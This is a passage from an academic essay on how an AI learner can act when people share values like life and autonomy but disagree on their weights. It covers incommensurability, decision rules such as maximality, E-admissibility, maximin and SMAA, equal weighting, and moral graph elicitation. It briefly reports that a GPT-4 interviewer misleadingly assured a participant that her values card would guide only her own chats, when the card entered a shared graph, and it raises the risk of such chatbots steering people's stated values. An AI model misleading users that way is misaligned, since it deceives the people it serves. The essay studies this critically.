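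Anyone who adopts one of these rules has taken a side on abortion, even if she has never weighed life against autonomy. Specification is therefore a poor way to avoid contested positions, although it works well for avoiding trade-off weights.

People can also reach agreement by being more concrete, for example by agreeing on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reasons. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that such agreements help keep a diverse society stable and let people show respect for those they disagree with.

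Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that agreements on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, are essential to writing constitutions. The shared values of life and autonomy are also abstractions, and therefore much of the guidance they give comes from specific cases that people have since agreed on. Considering specific cases produces some agreement even about abortion, since many opponents would allow it when pregnancy threatens the woman's life. But people still disagree about an ordinary unwanted pregnancy at eight weeks, and describing that case in more detail doesn't resolve the disagreement.

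### Whether there are weights to find

Some philosophers think Rawls asked for something that may not exist. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some ultimate values conflict by their nature and have no common measure, so people who choose one lose something it cannot replace. He did not think such choices were hopeless, and in later work he recommended compromises and provisional priorities that suit the circumstances. He also said the first duty of public life is to avoid extremes of suffering. A law that allows abortion early in pregnancy and restricts it later looks like one of Berlin's compromises, but it is also a contested position that committed people on both sides reject.

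Joseph Raz defined two options as incommensurable in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose someone could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career better. If the two were equal, adding a little to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. If she still thinks neither better after the rise, they were not equal. Raz held that reason does not determine the choice between such options, so she may reasonably choose either.

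In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argues that options like these can still be comparable, because one option can be "on a par" with another as well as better, worse or equally good. Her main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. She then imagines a dreadful painter, clearly less creative than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make him no longer comparable with Mozart. If no step does, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and their relation must be something other than better, worse or equally good.

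Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". A similar argument would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap never seems to leave something that isn't a heap. This is a strong objection to arguing in tiny steps, but it does not affect the example of the two careers, which shows that neither career is better and that they are not equal, whatever philosophers call that relation.

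Whether two options are on a par or incomparable may affect which choices between them are rational. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, distinguishes three senses in which a choice can be rationally permissible and argues that parity plays a role in practical reasoning that incomparability cannot. She also offers a proof that options on a par cannot be represented by giving each a range of values. If she is right, a learner's range of possible weights for autonomy represents uncertainty about the weight and does not show that life and autonomy are on a par.

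None of this affects the appendicitis patient, because operating is clearly better for her. For abortion, claiming parity or incommensurability takes a side. If ending a pregnancy and continuing it are on a par, then neither choice is wrong and the woman may make either, which most defenders of abortion believe and opponents deny. Someone who wants to avoid taking a position has to make the weaker claim that they don't know whether one choice is better or the two are on a par.

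### Whether abstaining takes a side

Even that modest claim may have political effects. A person with some influence who declines to weigh life against autonomy leaves in place arrangements that already reflect other people's weighting. Rawls observed that existing institutions in effect set how much skill and need count in wages, and that because powerful groups influence the result, it may not match anybody's idea of fairness. Similarly, declining to judge an abortion law helps preserve a ban in one state and legal access in another. Delay also has consequences, since a pregnancy continues while an adviser decides. Fisher and colleagues had effects like these in mind when they argued that silence favours the stronger side.

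This is correct as a claim about effects, but a person can contribute to an outcome without making the judgement that would justify it. A court clerk who files a ruling in favour of abortion rights helps it take effect. If she would file the opposite ruling just as promptly, her work shows no preference for either side.

Many people have limited roles of this sort. A surgeon can explain the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient, and an official can apply a statute without asking whether she would have voted for it. Leaving the decision to the appendicitis patient works very well because nearly everyone agrees that it is hers to make.

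Deferring works less well for abortion, because people disagree about who should decide. A doctor who leaves the decision to the woman is doing what supporters of legal abortion think every doctor should do. To someone who believes that a fetus is a person, the doctor seems to be letting one party to a dispute judge it. Leaving the decision to the law is more even-handed, since laws differ from place to place and either side can try to change them. But a law can be unjust. Officials who enforced bans on interracial marriage in 1958 could have said they were leaving a difficult question to the law. Someone who takes shared values seriously can't always defer, because those values are sometimes the reason to disobey.

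The limited role also has to fit the person's situation. Legislators and voters cannot leave abortion to the law, because they make the law. A doctor who believes that abortion is killing will not be reassured that someone else made the decision if she has to perform the abortion. She may be allowed to decline, but if she is the only doctor within reach, her refusal decides the matter for the patient. The reply from limited roles is convincing for people who inform or carry out a decision that is really made elsewhere, but much less so for those who make the decision or are the only ones who can carry it out.

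### What the values settle

Valuing life and autonomy is enough to settle some questions, even about abortion. Forcing a woman to end a pregnancy she wants to continue violates her autonomy and kills the fetus, so both sides of the debate condemn it. Lying to a patient about the risks of a procedure takes away her control and may endanger her. If a complication will kill both the woman and the fetus unless doctors end the pregnancy, refusing to act saves neither, so most people would want the doctors to act, except those who think directly killing an innocent person is always wrong.

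The values that conflict over firearms can guide people in the same way. A gun owner with small children might buy a safe that she can open in seconds but they can't open. This makes her home safer and barely reduces her ability to defend herself, so it is a good choice under nearly any weighting of safety against self-defence. Whether the law should require her to buy one is a separate question, because it depends on what the state may enforce.

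Values also continue to matter after someone has acted against them. On Ross's theory, a person who rightly breaks a promise still has a duty to the friend she let down, and it would be natural for her to apologise and try to make up for it. A doctor who isolates an infectious patient should likewise explain why, make him comfortable and release him as soon as possible. She can know this without knowing exactly how great the danger to other people had to be to justify isolating him.

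But suppose a healthy woman is eight weeks pregnant, does not want to be, and could safely end or continue the pregnancy. An adviser who knows only that life and autonomy matter can tell her the medical facts, describe what people on each side find important, and make sure nobody is pressuring her. If she asks whether an abortion would be wrong, the adviser cannot answer from the shared values alone. The adviser would also need a weight for life against autonomy, a judgement about the fetus's moral status, or a view about what respect for life requires, and people who share both values disagree about all three.

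## Decision rules for a learner that does not know the weights

An adviser who can't say whether an abortion would be wrong may still have to recommend something in other cases where life and autonomy conflict. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without settled weights for the two values, and an invented case shows how the rules differ.

An elderly woman who has had several bad falls is about to leave hospital, and a program has to recommend where she should live. She could go home with a daily nurse (X), stay with a relative who is out all day (Y), move to a nursing home where staff restrict her movements (Z), or rent a sheltered flat with a warden (V). The program scores each option for autonomy and for life, multiplies the autonomy score by w and the life score by 1 − w, and adds the results. From uncontested choices, it has learned only that w lies between 0.091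 and 0.909.

| Option | Autonomy | Life | Total if w = 0.091 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: home with a nurse | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Y: relative's house | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z: nursing home | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| V: sheltered flat | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

### Preferring an option only if it wins at every weight

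The most cautious rule keeps the whole set of possible weights and ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher total at every weight in the set. This rule ranks X above Y, because X's total is 0.6 + 0.3w, which is always above 0.5. It also ranks V above Y. But Z's total is 0.9 − 0.6w, so X has a higher total than Z only if w is above one third, and the rule ranks neither above the other.

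This lack of preference is not indifference, because a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, as in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. Raising Z's life score by 0.01 only moves the threshold from 0.333 to 0.341, and the program still has no preference.

Standard expected utility theory does not allow this, because its completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

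In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) studied agents that drop completeness but keep the other axioms. One of these axioms, independence, requires that a preference between two options survive when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. They proved that such an agent's preferences always match some set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set supports the preference. In the hospital case, each possible w gives one of these functions. An agent that accepts the other axioms must therefore use a unanimity rule of this kind, but the theorem does not determine which functions belong in its set.

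That choice matters because a single extreme weight can stop the program from preferring one option to another. If the developer raised the lower limit for w from 0.091 to 0.35, perhaps because anything lower seemed unreasonable, X would beat Z at every remaining weight. The program would then recommend home care, although nobody had learned anything new about the woman or about what people value.

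### Choosing among the options that remain

The program has eliminated Y but still has to choose among X, Z and V. Under a rule called maximality, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, it may choose any option that no single rival beats at every weight. V qualifies, since X beats it only if w is above 0.222 and Z beats it only if w is below 0.444.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows only options that are best for at least one weight. V beats X only when w is below 0.222 and beats Z only when w is above 0.444, so it is never best. The program may therefore choose only X or Z.

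*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares maximality and E-admissibility for an agent who is unsure about probabilities instead of weights, but the arithmetic is the same. In the paper's example, one bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality allows all three options, but E-admissibility excludes the certain 0.4 because, whatever the probability, at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more.

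Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, also show that the two rules usually agree if the agent can choose between options at random. In the hospital case, tossing a coin between X and Z gives an average of 0.6 for autonomy and 0.75 for life, which is better than V on both values. This is a good argument against V for an agency that places thousands of patients and cares only about averages. It is less persuasive for one woman, because she will get only one of the two outcomes, living at home or in a nursing home.

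The argument is also weaker if the range of weights reflects disagreement between people. Someone whose w is 0.1 ranks the nursing home first, someone whose w is 0.9 ranks home care first, and both rank the sheltered flat second. If they have to agree on one option, the flat is the obvious compromise, but E-admissibility would exclude it. Levi's rule makes more sense for an agent trying to act on one correct weight than for a group trying to agree.

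A third rule, maximin, selects the option whose worst possible total is highest. In the betting example it selects the certain 0.4, and in the hospital case it selects X, which never scores below 0.63. Levi used this type of test to choose among options that had already passed E-admissibility.

Maximin's choice depends on where the developer puts zero on each scale, even though the rule seems neutral about the weights. Suppose she moves the zero on the life scale by subtracting 0.6 from every life score. The difference between any two options at any given weight stays the same, so maximality and E-admissibility give the same answers. But X's worst total falls to 0.08, while Z now scores 0.3 at every weight, so maximin switches from home care to the nursing home. The bets avoid this problem because their payoffs are all on one scale. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*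 (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with others, including maximax, which goes by an option's best possible total and also depends on where the zeros are.

### Counting the weights in favour of each option

Another approach is to ask how many of the possible weights support each option. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) presents a method for this, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, for groups of decision makers who have not stated their preferences. The method finds the possible weights that would make each option the best, and gives the option an acceptability index based on how many there are.

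The possible weights cover an interval of length 0.818. X beats Z for weights from 0.333 to 0.909, an interval of length 0.576. X therefore wins on about 70 percent of the possible weights and Z on about 30 percent.

The method can also give the typical weights of someone who would choose each option, which here are about 0.62 for X and 0.21 for Z. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*, used typical weights to compare plans for Helsinki's port when they could not use the decision makers' own preferences. A program could similarly help the woman leaving hospital, without taking a side, by telling her that home care is the better choice for anyone who gives autonomy at least half as much weight as life.

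Recommending X because it wins under 70 percent of the weights does require taking a side, because that figure assumes that every value of w is equally likely. The developer could just as easily describe a person's values by the ratio of autonomy's weight to life's weight, which runs from 0.1 to 10. X wins when this ratio is above 0.5, so if every ratio is equally likely, X wins 96 percent of the time. If she instead divides life's weight by autonomy's, the range is still 0.1 to 10, but X wins only when the ratio is below 2. If every value of this ratio is equally likely, that happens 19 percent of the time. All three calculations use the same limits and no evidence about which values between them are more likely, yet the third strongly favours Z.

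Surveys could provide evidence about which weights are common, but the program would then be following popular opinion on how to trade life for autonomy. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001), a later version of the method, also uses probability distributions for uncertain scores. A developer could treat the moral status of a fetus this way, but she would have to decide how likely each level of moral status was, and the two sides disagree mostly about that.

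### Equal weights

A developer might prefer to set both weights at 0.5 and ignore the interval. Equal weights have made surprisingly good predictions. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes an attempt to predict how highly the University of Oregon's psychology faculty would rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings, though just 23 students could be compared. A statistical model that calculated the best weights for test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college had a correlation of 0.38 on new data. Weighting the three equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

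Wainer (1976) explained this mathematically in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*. He considered independent predictors, all on the same scale, whose true weights are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. He calculated that setting every weight to 0.5 loses an average of 1/96 of the variance for each predictor, or about 2 percent for two predictors. He seems to have missed a factor of two, because the average square of a number spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 is 1/48. The corrected loss for two predictors is about 4 percent, which is still small, and it is smaller if the predictors are positively correlated. For example, students with high test scores tend to have good grades too, so it makes little difference which counts for more.

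McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that this reasoning doesn't carry over to difficult decisions. In those decisions, once the clearly inferior options are removed, the rest can usually do better on one value only by doing worse on another, so scores on the two values tend to be negatively correlated. In the hospital case, the correlation between autonomy and life is −0.58 across all four options and −0.96 without Y. McClelland calculated that at a correlation of −0.93, equal weights would explain only 12.4 percent of the variance in the ratings of someone whose true weights were 0.75 and 0.25.

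Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found the same problem in a motoring club's scores for 24 cars on 11 features. Some features conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration, and three ways of weighting the features gave different best cars.

Dawes and McClelland both discuss a case from 1974, when police in Denver wanted to adopt hollow-point bullets, which they considered more likely to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused much worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets. The policymakers named three aims (stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders) but could not agree on how to weight them. Hammond and Adelman therefore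 suggested equal weights, which led to a bullet that did better on all three aims than the one the police were using. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

The new bullet was better than the old one at any weights, just as X is better than Y, and that may be why everyone accepted it, though Dawes presents the case as a success for equal weighting. The weights mattered only for choosing among the best of the new bullets. McClelland reanalysed the ratings of 80 bullets on stopping power and avoiding injury, and found that only three were best at some weighting. The best choice changed when the weight on stopping power reached 0.33 and again at 0.54. Someone who gave stopping power a weight of 0.7 would have got only 65 percent of the possible value from the bullet that equal weights selected. According to Dawes, eight bullets were not inferior to any other single bullet, so the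 five of these that were never best were presumably in the same position as V.

The result of equal weighting also depends on how many values the developer lists. The experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting all three aims equally in effect counted one aim twice and left stopping power with one third of the weight. McClelland's best bullet changes at almost exactly that weight. In the hospital case, if the developer added health to the list with the same scores as life, autonomy's share would fall from a half to a third, and X and Z would tie.

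### A series of swaps

A program with incomplete preferences can also make a series of choices that each seem acceptable and end up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it has arranged home care for the woman (X), and a room becomes free in the nursing home (Z). Neither option is better at every weight, so the program may switch from X to Z. Later, a relative offers her a room (Y). Y is better than Z if w is above two thirds and worse if it is below, so the program may switch again. The woman now has Y, which is worse than X at every weight.

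Philosophers call such cases money pumps, because a trader could charge a small fee for each swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses them to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent can't suffer a guaranteed loss from any finite combination of bets if each bet is clearly better than not betting. But their proof doesn't apply here, because the program switched to options that were not clearly better.

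One solution is to switch only to an option that is better at every weight. The program would then keep X, but it would have kept Z if it had started with Z, so the woman's future would depend on which place happened to become available first.

A more flexible rule is for the program to remember the options it has given up and refuse any option that is worse than one of them at every weight. It could still move from X to Z, but it could not then move to Y. This prevents the bad result without requiring a weight. However, two patients in the same nursing home with the same offer from a relative might get different advice because only one of them had previously turned down home care. Gustafsson would reject this rule because he thinks rational choice should depend only on what an agent can still bring about. His principle is attractive when past choices have no bearing on the present one. Here,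 though, the program can avoid a plainly bad sequence only by taking its past choices into account, and doing so seems better than adopting a weight it has no evidence for. The rule does require a reliable record of those choices, which a program that starts afresh at every appointment would not have.

Even if the program remembers past options, it could recommend home care to one woman and the nursing home to another in identical circumstances. The developer could prevent this by having it always choose home care when neither option is better at every weight, but then the program would be taking a position in favour of home care.

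### Asking, deferring and keeping options open

The program could ask the woman whether staying alive matters more than twice as much to her as controlling her own life. That one question is enough in her case, because Z is better if the answer is yes, and X is at least as good if the answer is no.

Asking can take much longer when there are more values. Newman cites an application to energy policy in which assessing one person's preferences over 11 considerations took eight hours. McClelland found that people can often skip most of this work, because knowing which value matters more recovers much of what equal weights lose. With the Denver bullets, weights of 0.67 and 0.33 in the correct order achieved at least 88 percent of the possible value, whatever the exact weights were. In the hospital case, learning the order is enough if the woman puts autonomy first, but not if she puts life first,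 because w could still be on either side of one third.

The decision rules differ on whether the program should ask. Suppose that asking loses the program c points, whatever the answer, and that she answers accurately. At any given weight, asking leads to the better of X and Z, but with c points fewer than if the program had chosen that option immediately. Asking is therefore never best at any weight, so E-admissibility rules it out, however small c is. This is absurd, and it happens because the rule compares the options at each weight as if the program already knew that weight, which would make the question pointless.

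Under maximality, the program may ask as long as c is below 0.218, the most it could lose by choosing X immediately. If every value of w is equally likely, choosing X loses only 0.032 on average, so asking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.032. The program therefore has to assume something about which weights are likely before it can decide how much effort to spend on finding out someone's weights, and this is the same assumption that made the 70 percent figure unreliable.

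A program that defers to someone else doesn't need weights, but the result then depends on that person's weights. A daughter terrified of another fall may choose differently from a nurse who has watched patients decline in care homes. Deferring also makes the program less useful. When w can be anywhere from 0.091 to 0.909, few serious conflicts have an option that wins at every weight. If the program deferred in all the others, it would help mainly with choices such as X over Y, where people hardly need help.

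Keeping options open is a good compromise when mistakes are reversible. The woman could try living at home for a month while the nursing home holds a room for her. She would have to pay a month's fees and would risk another fall, which could be fatal. If she is unhappy or unsafe at home, she can still move, and by then she will know more about what she wants.

For abortion, the same rule favours one side. A woman who waits another week can usually still end her pregnancy, but ending it can't be undone. A program that always recommended the more reversible step would tell her to wait, and would repeat that advice every week until an abortion was no longer available.

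## Asking people for their values instead of their positions

All of these decision rules start from what the learner already knows about people's values. A developer could also collect better data by asking people what matters to them in a situation instead of what they think should happen. Developers usually skip this step. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that they tend to assume people's preferences are concrete expressions of their values.

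In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about their values, people judge which values are wiser than others, and a program combines their judgements into a graph that developers could use to train a language model. The researchers tried the interviews and judgements with 500 Americans.

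### The interview

The method uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes. The interview is therefore designed to find out what a person pays attention to when she chooses. Two people who both value honesty may pay attention to different things, such as the strength of the evidence for a claim or how a listener might misread it, and the method treats these as two values.

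Each participant picks a question that someone might ask ChatGPT and explains what ChatGPT should consider in answering it. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing it protects. If she is stuck, the chatbot can ask for a story from her life or about someone she admires. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and she can edit the card. In the trial, 97 percent of participants got a card.

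Klingefjord and colleagues publish the interview that began with the answer about abortion that a language model rated most ideological. The question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The participant wrote that the girl should not have one, because life is sacred to God and the baby has a soul. When the chatbot asked about the participant's own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card would guide only ChatGPT's interactions with her and asked again, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians".

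The card leaves out her position on abortion, as intended, but it also leaves out the value of human life, which was one of her first reasons. It keeps a value she had rejected, a general respect for people's religions. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the cards go into a shared graph. The method can therefore discard a shared value along with the position attached to it, though one interview is not enough to tell how often this happens.

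This risk comes partly from how the researchers identify slogans. They count "Abortion is Murder" as ideological, though a person who says it may be making a sincere scope judgement about the fetus. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial by the researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, even describes "Every Life is Precious" as a partisan line that the chatbot should look past. Like "parental rights", the phrase is one side's slogan but also expresses something that most people on the other side believe.

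In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and people who had started with ideological answers were as satisfied as everyone else. These ratings could mean that the chatbot understood them, or that people tend to accept a flattering and plausible summary. Some participants never saw a card written from their own words, because the program showed them an existing card if it found a close match. Still, 95 percent said that the matched card represented them well.

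Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn that in long conversations with an AI system it becomes hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They are writing about methods that store values as plain text, but the warning applies equally to a 15-minute interview by GPT-4. Having different models interview the same person and comparing the cards would help measure the chatbot's influence. As another check, participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) compared descriptions of their values before learning which came from an AI system, then discussed where its assessment differed from their own.

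### Which value is wiser

When two values lead to different answers, a model needs more than the cards to decide which one to follow. In the second stage, participants therefore judge whether one value is wiser than another in a context, such as advising someone in distress. The researchers define a value as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one in that context. This might be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one adequately with other values.

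People find it hard to judge in the abstract whether one value is wiser than another, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one to the other. In one story, a person who forced herself to stick to routines talks with a friend about astronomy, spends hours reading about it, and realises that curiosity motivates her better than discipline. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most people agree and few think the change goes the wrong way, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one.

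The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. A value can therefore rank first without receiving the most direct votes. Suppose that three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. D has only one incoming arrow, but it receives most of A's score, and in the standard version of the algorithm it scores about 13 percent higher than A.

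Whether these arrows amount to trade-off weights depends on the reason for each arrow. The arrow from discipline to curiosity need not be one. According to the story, both values are ways to gain a sense of achievement, and curiosity is the better way. That claim is closer to specifying a value, or to a factual belief about motivation, than to weighing the two values against each other.

An arrow is different when it depends on how values are balanced against each other. Suppose one card leads ChatGPT to help the girl make her own decision, while another leads it to urge her to continue the pregnancy. Preferring the first answer implies a minimum weight for autonomy, just as choosing to permit an abortion does. If that answer scores 1 point higher on autonomy and half a point lower on life, autonomy must have more than a third of the combined weight. Participants don't see this number, and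 it applies only in that context and assumes that the fetus counts to some extent.

Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that nothing is traded away, because someone who has learned the wiser value no longer needs the old one. This is a good answer if everyone agrees that the new value preserves what mattered in the old one, but people disagree about that in the case of abortion. An opponent of abortion will not think that "help her decide" gives enough weight to the life of the fetus just because a story presents it as a gain in wisdom.

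The stories also give GPT-4 a second way to influence the result, since the researchers instruct it to make each change look like a plausible improvement. They compare this to citizens' deliberation, in which people hear reasons before they vote, and 70.3 percent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But people deliberating normally hear from more than one side. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could find out by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

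Training a model on the graph would make weights more explicit. One method the researchers suggest is to write an answer based on each value, order the answers by the values' places in the graph, and train a reward model on that order. The reward model would give every answer a single score, as it does when trained on ordinary preferences. Another method is to have people or a language model rate each answer by how well it follows the highest-ranked value for the context. This method needs no numerical weights, but only because it ignores every other value in that context.

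The method better handles conflicts that people cannot resolve, because it leaves them out. Participants saw no reason to call igniting a child's curiosity wiser than fostering a healthy family environment, or the reverse, so the graph does not rank the two. If the graph's arrows form a circle, the researchers suggest training separate models for different people or holding a vote.

### What 500 Americans agreed on

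The 500 participants were representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose among three questions that the researchers expected to be divisive: one about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and one about which weapons the rioters used on January 6th. None of the questions was about gun laws, so the trial provides no evidence about that dispute. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

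Participants agreed that helping a confused person engage with her confusion was wiser than encouraging her to follow her intuition. They also thought it better for ChatGPT to help people explore and criticise different views than to list the views as bullet points. The winning religious value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT considers a person's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The participant who wrote that abortion is murder had quite a different view, because she thought the Bible had already answered the question.

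A value called "Informed Autonomy" also climbed in the PageRank order as more participants judged the stories, while slipping slightly in the count of direct votes. It was the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, appearing in about 13 of 60 such conversations (22 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take its rise as a sign that the method brings expertise to the top without anyone choosing the experts in advance. But the researchers did choose whose experience to count as expertise when they interpreted the result. An opponent of abortion might have looked instead for people whose mothers had considered aborting them. In the researchers' own table of examples, the value behind "leftist abortion policies" is also encouraging a person to make her own choice. So the graph may have moved towards one side's view of who should decide.

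According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans and Democrats began with slightly different values but often agreed that a third was wiser. To confirm this, the institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but judged the same third value to be wiser. Among 500 people, some such pairs would probably turn up even if the two parties mostly disagreed. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the institute had to drop only two because people disagreed about the direction, which is stronger evidence of agreement. Both parties also said they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT, Republicans more than Democrats.

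The researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought theirs was fairly placed. This result is separate from the 89.1 percent who felt well represented. People can accept that a process treated their value fairly without adopting the winning value, much as voters accept an election they lost.

For comparison, the researchers ran two more studies of 300 people each, in which participants wrote and voted on short rules for a chatbot. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question about whether people trusted the process and felt it captured what they cared about. This makes the high satisfaction more impressive, though 15 minutes of personal attention may explain some of the difference.

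People who disagree about abortion can agree about these values partly because the girl is asking for advice, which ChatGPT can give without saying whether abortion should be legal. Someone on either side can want her to receive kindness, good information and time with people she trusts. This agreement is useful because giving advice is a large part of what chatbots do. But it concerns how an adviser should behave, so it would not help a model answer questions about whether an abortion is wrong or how a legislator should vote on a ban.

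### From the graph to a trained model

The trial is an early result because participants judged the process rather than a model that had learned from it. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

*WiseLLama-8B* describes a small language model that the institute released in 2024. The institute trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on example answers and preference comparisons to reply thoughtfully to harmful, painful or exploratory questions. The model marks parts of its replies with the consideration that inspired them, so a user can see, for example, that a suggestion to try extreme sports came from the value of feeling fully alive. But the training conversations were synthetic. The institute used a series of prompts to have a language model work out what deserved attention in each situation, so WiseLLama cannot show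 how a model would behave after learning from a graph built by the public.

Work on full-stack alignment makes the method part of a larger programme to align institutions such as markets and governments with people's values at the same time as AI systems. Edelman and colleagues argue that these institutions need "thick" models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. A ranking of answers about abortion records neither, and a written rule may be only a slogan. They present moral graph elicitation as an example of a thick model, but describe such models as "still mostly theoretical" and leave open whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations.

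### Letting the values conflict

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) list the values that bear on a situation without judging which is wiser. They had GPT-4 generate 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had written, and label each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or either, depending on the context. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, the list includes both honesty, which opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved of 91 percent of the values, rights and duties, and of 87 percent of the labels.

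Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 Americans from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with a sample of the list, and found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. This fits the idea that people share values more widely than positions, though differences may exist that the study did not detect. The labels can still contain positions. When GPT-4 labels the right to life as opposing an abortion, the label assumes that the right covers the fetus. The label "either" can leave that question open.

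The researchers used this data to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which can list the values itself. When they wanted a verdict, they had to bring weights back. Their formula is

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where R is how relevant a value v is to an action a, and V(v|a) is how far the value supports or opposes it. Suppose that honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and fully opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.7 and fully supports it. The total is −0.2, so the lie is wrong. If honesty's relevance were 0.6, the total would be +0.1 and the lie would be acceptable.

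Relevance is therefore a trade-off weight, but Kaleido learned it by distinguishing the values that GPT-4 had listed for a situation from values that it had listed for other situations. Its relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value rather than how much the value should count. They correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. On two of four sets of moral judgements, the formula did much better than always giving the most common verdict, but on the other two it was less than two percentage points better.

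A developer could instead openly set how much weight each value gets. In an experiment from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a language model receives a profile of 60 moral values, each weighted from 0 to 1 by importance, and uses it to judge whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. Anyone can inspect and dispute these weights, but the developer still needs a source for them.

Kaleido may be more useful for recognising when a verdict would be contested. Sorensen and colleagues measured the entropy of its verdicts, which is high when the model is uncertain whether the values on balance support or oppose an action. High entropy helped predict which moral scenarios were ambiguous and which social norms annotators thought people would disagree about, although nobody had trained Kaleido to predict either. When entropy is high, a chatbot could set out the values on each side and give no verdict.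 This method might miss disputes that are mainly about facts, such as whether a licensing law would reduce shootings, because both sides may be appealing to the same value, public safety.

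## Filtering and balancing contested content in training data

Interviews and lists like Kaleido's require new data about values. Most training data already exists, with values and positions mixed together. A developer who uses it can only choose what to leave out and how much to include from each side.

### Marking content as contested

Both filtering and balancing require deciding which content is contested. The easiest method is to mark every document that mentions a contested topic, such as abortion or gun laws. But people agree about many things within these topics. Nearly everyone would accept that a doctor must not lie to a patient about the risks of an abortion, or that a gun owner should keep a loaded pistol away from a toddler. A topic filter deletes sentences like these, which teach a learner how shared values apply where it most needs guidance. The filter also misses text that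 points towards a position without naming the topic. In *EVALUESTEER*, for example, the reward model predicted a person's view of abortion from their religious and family attitudes.

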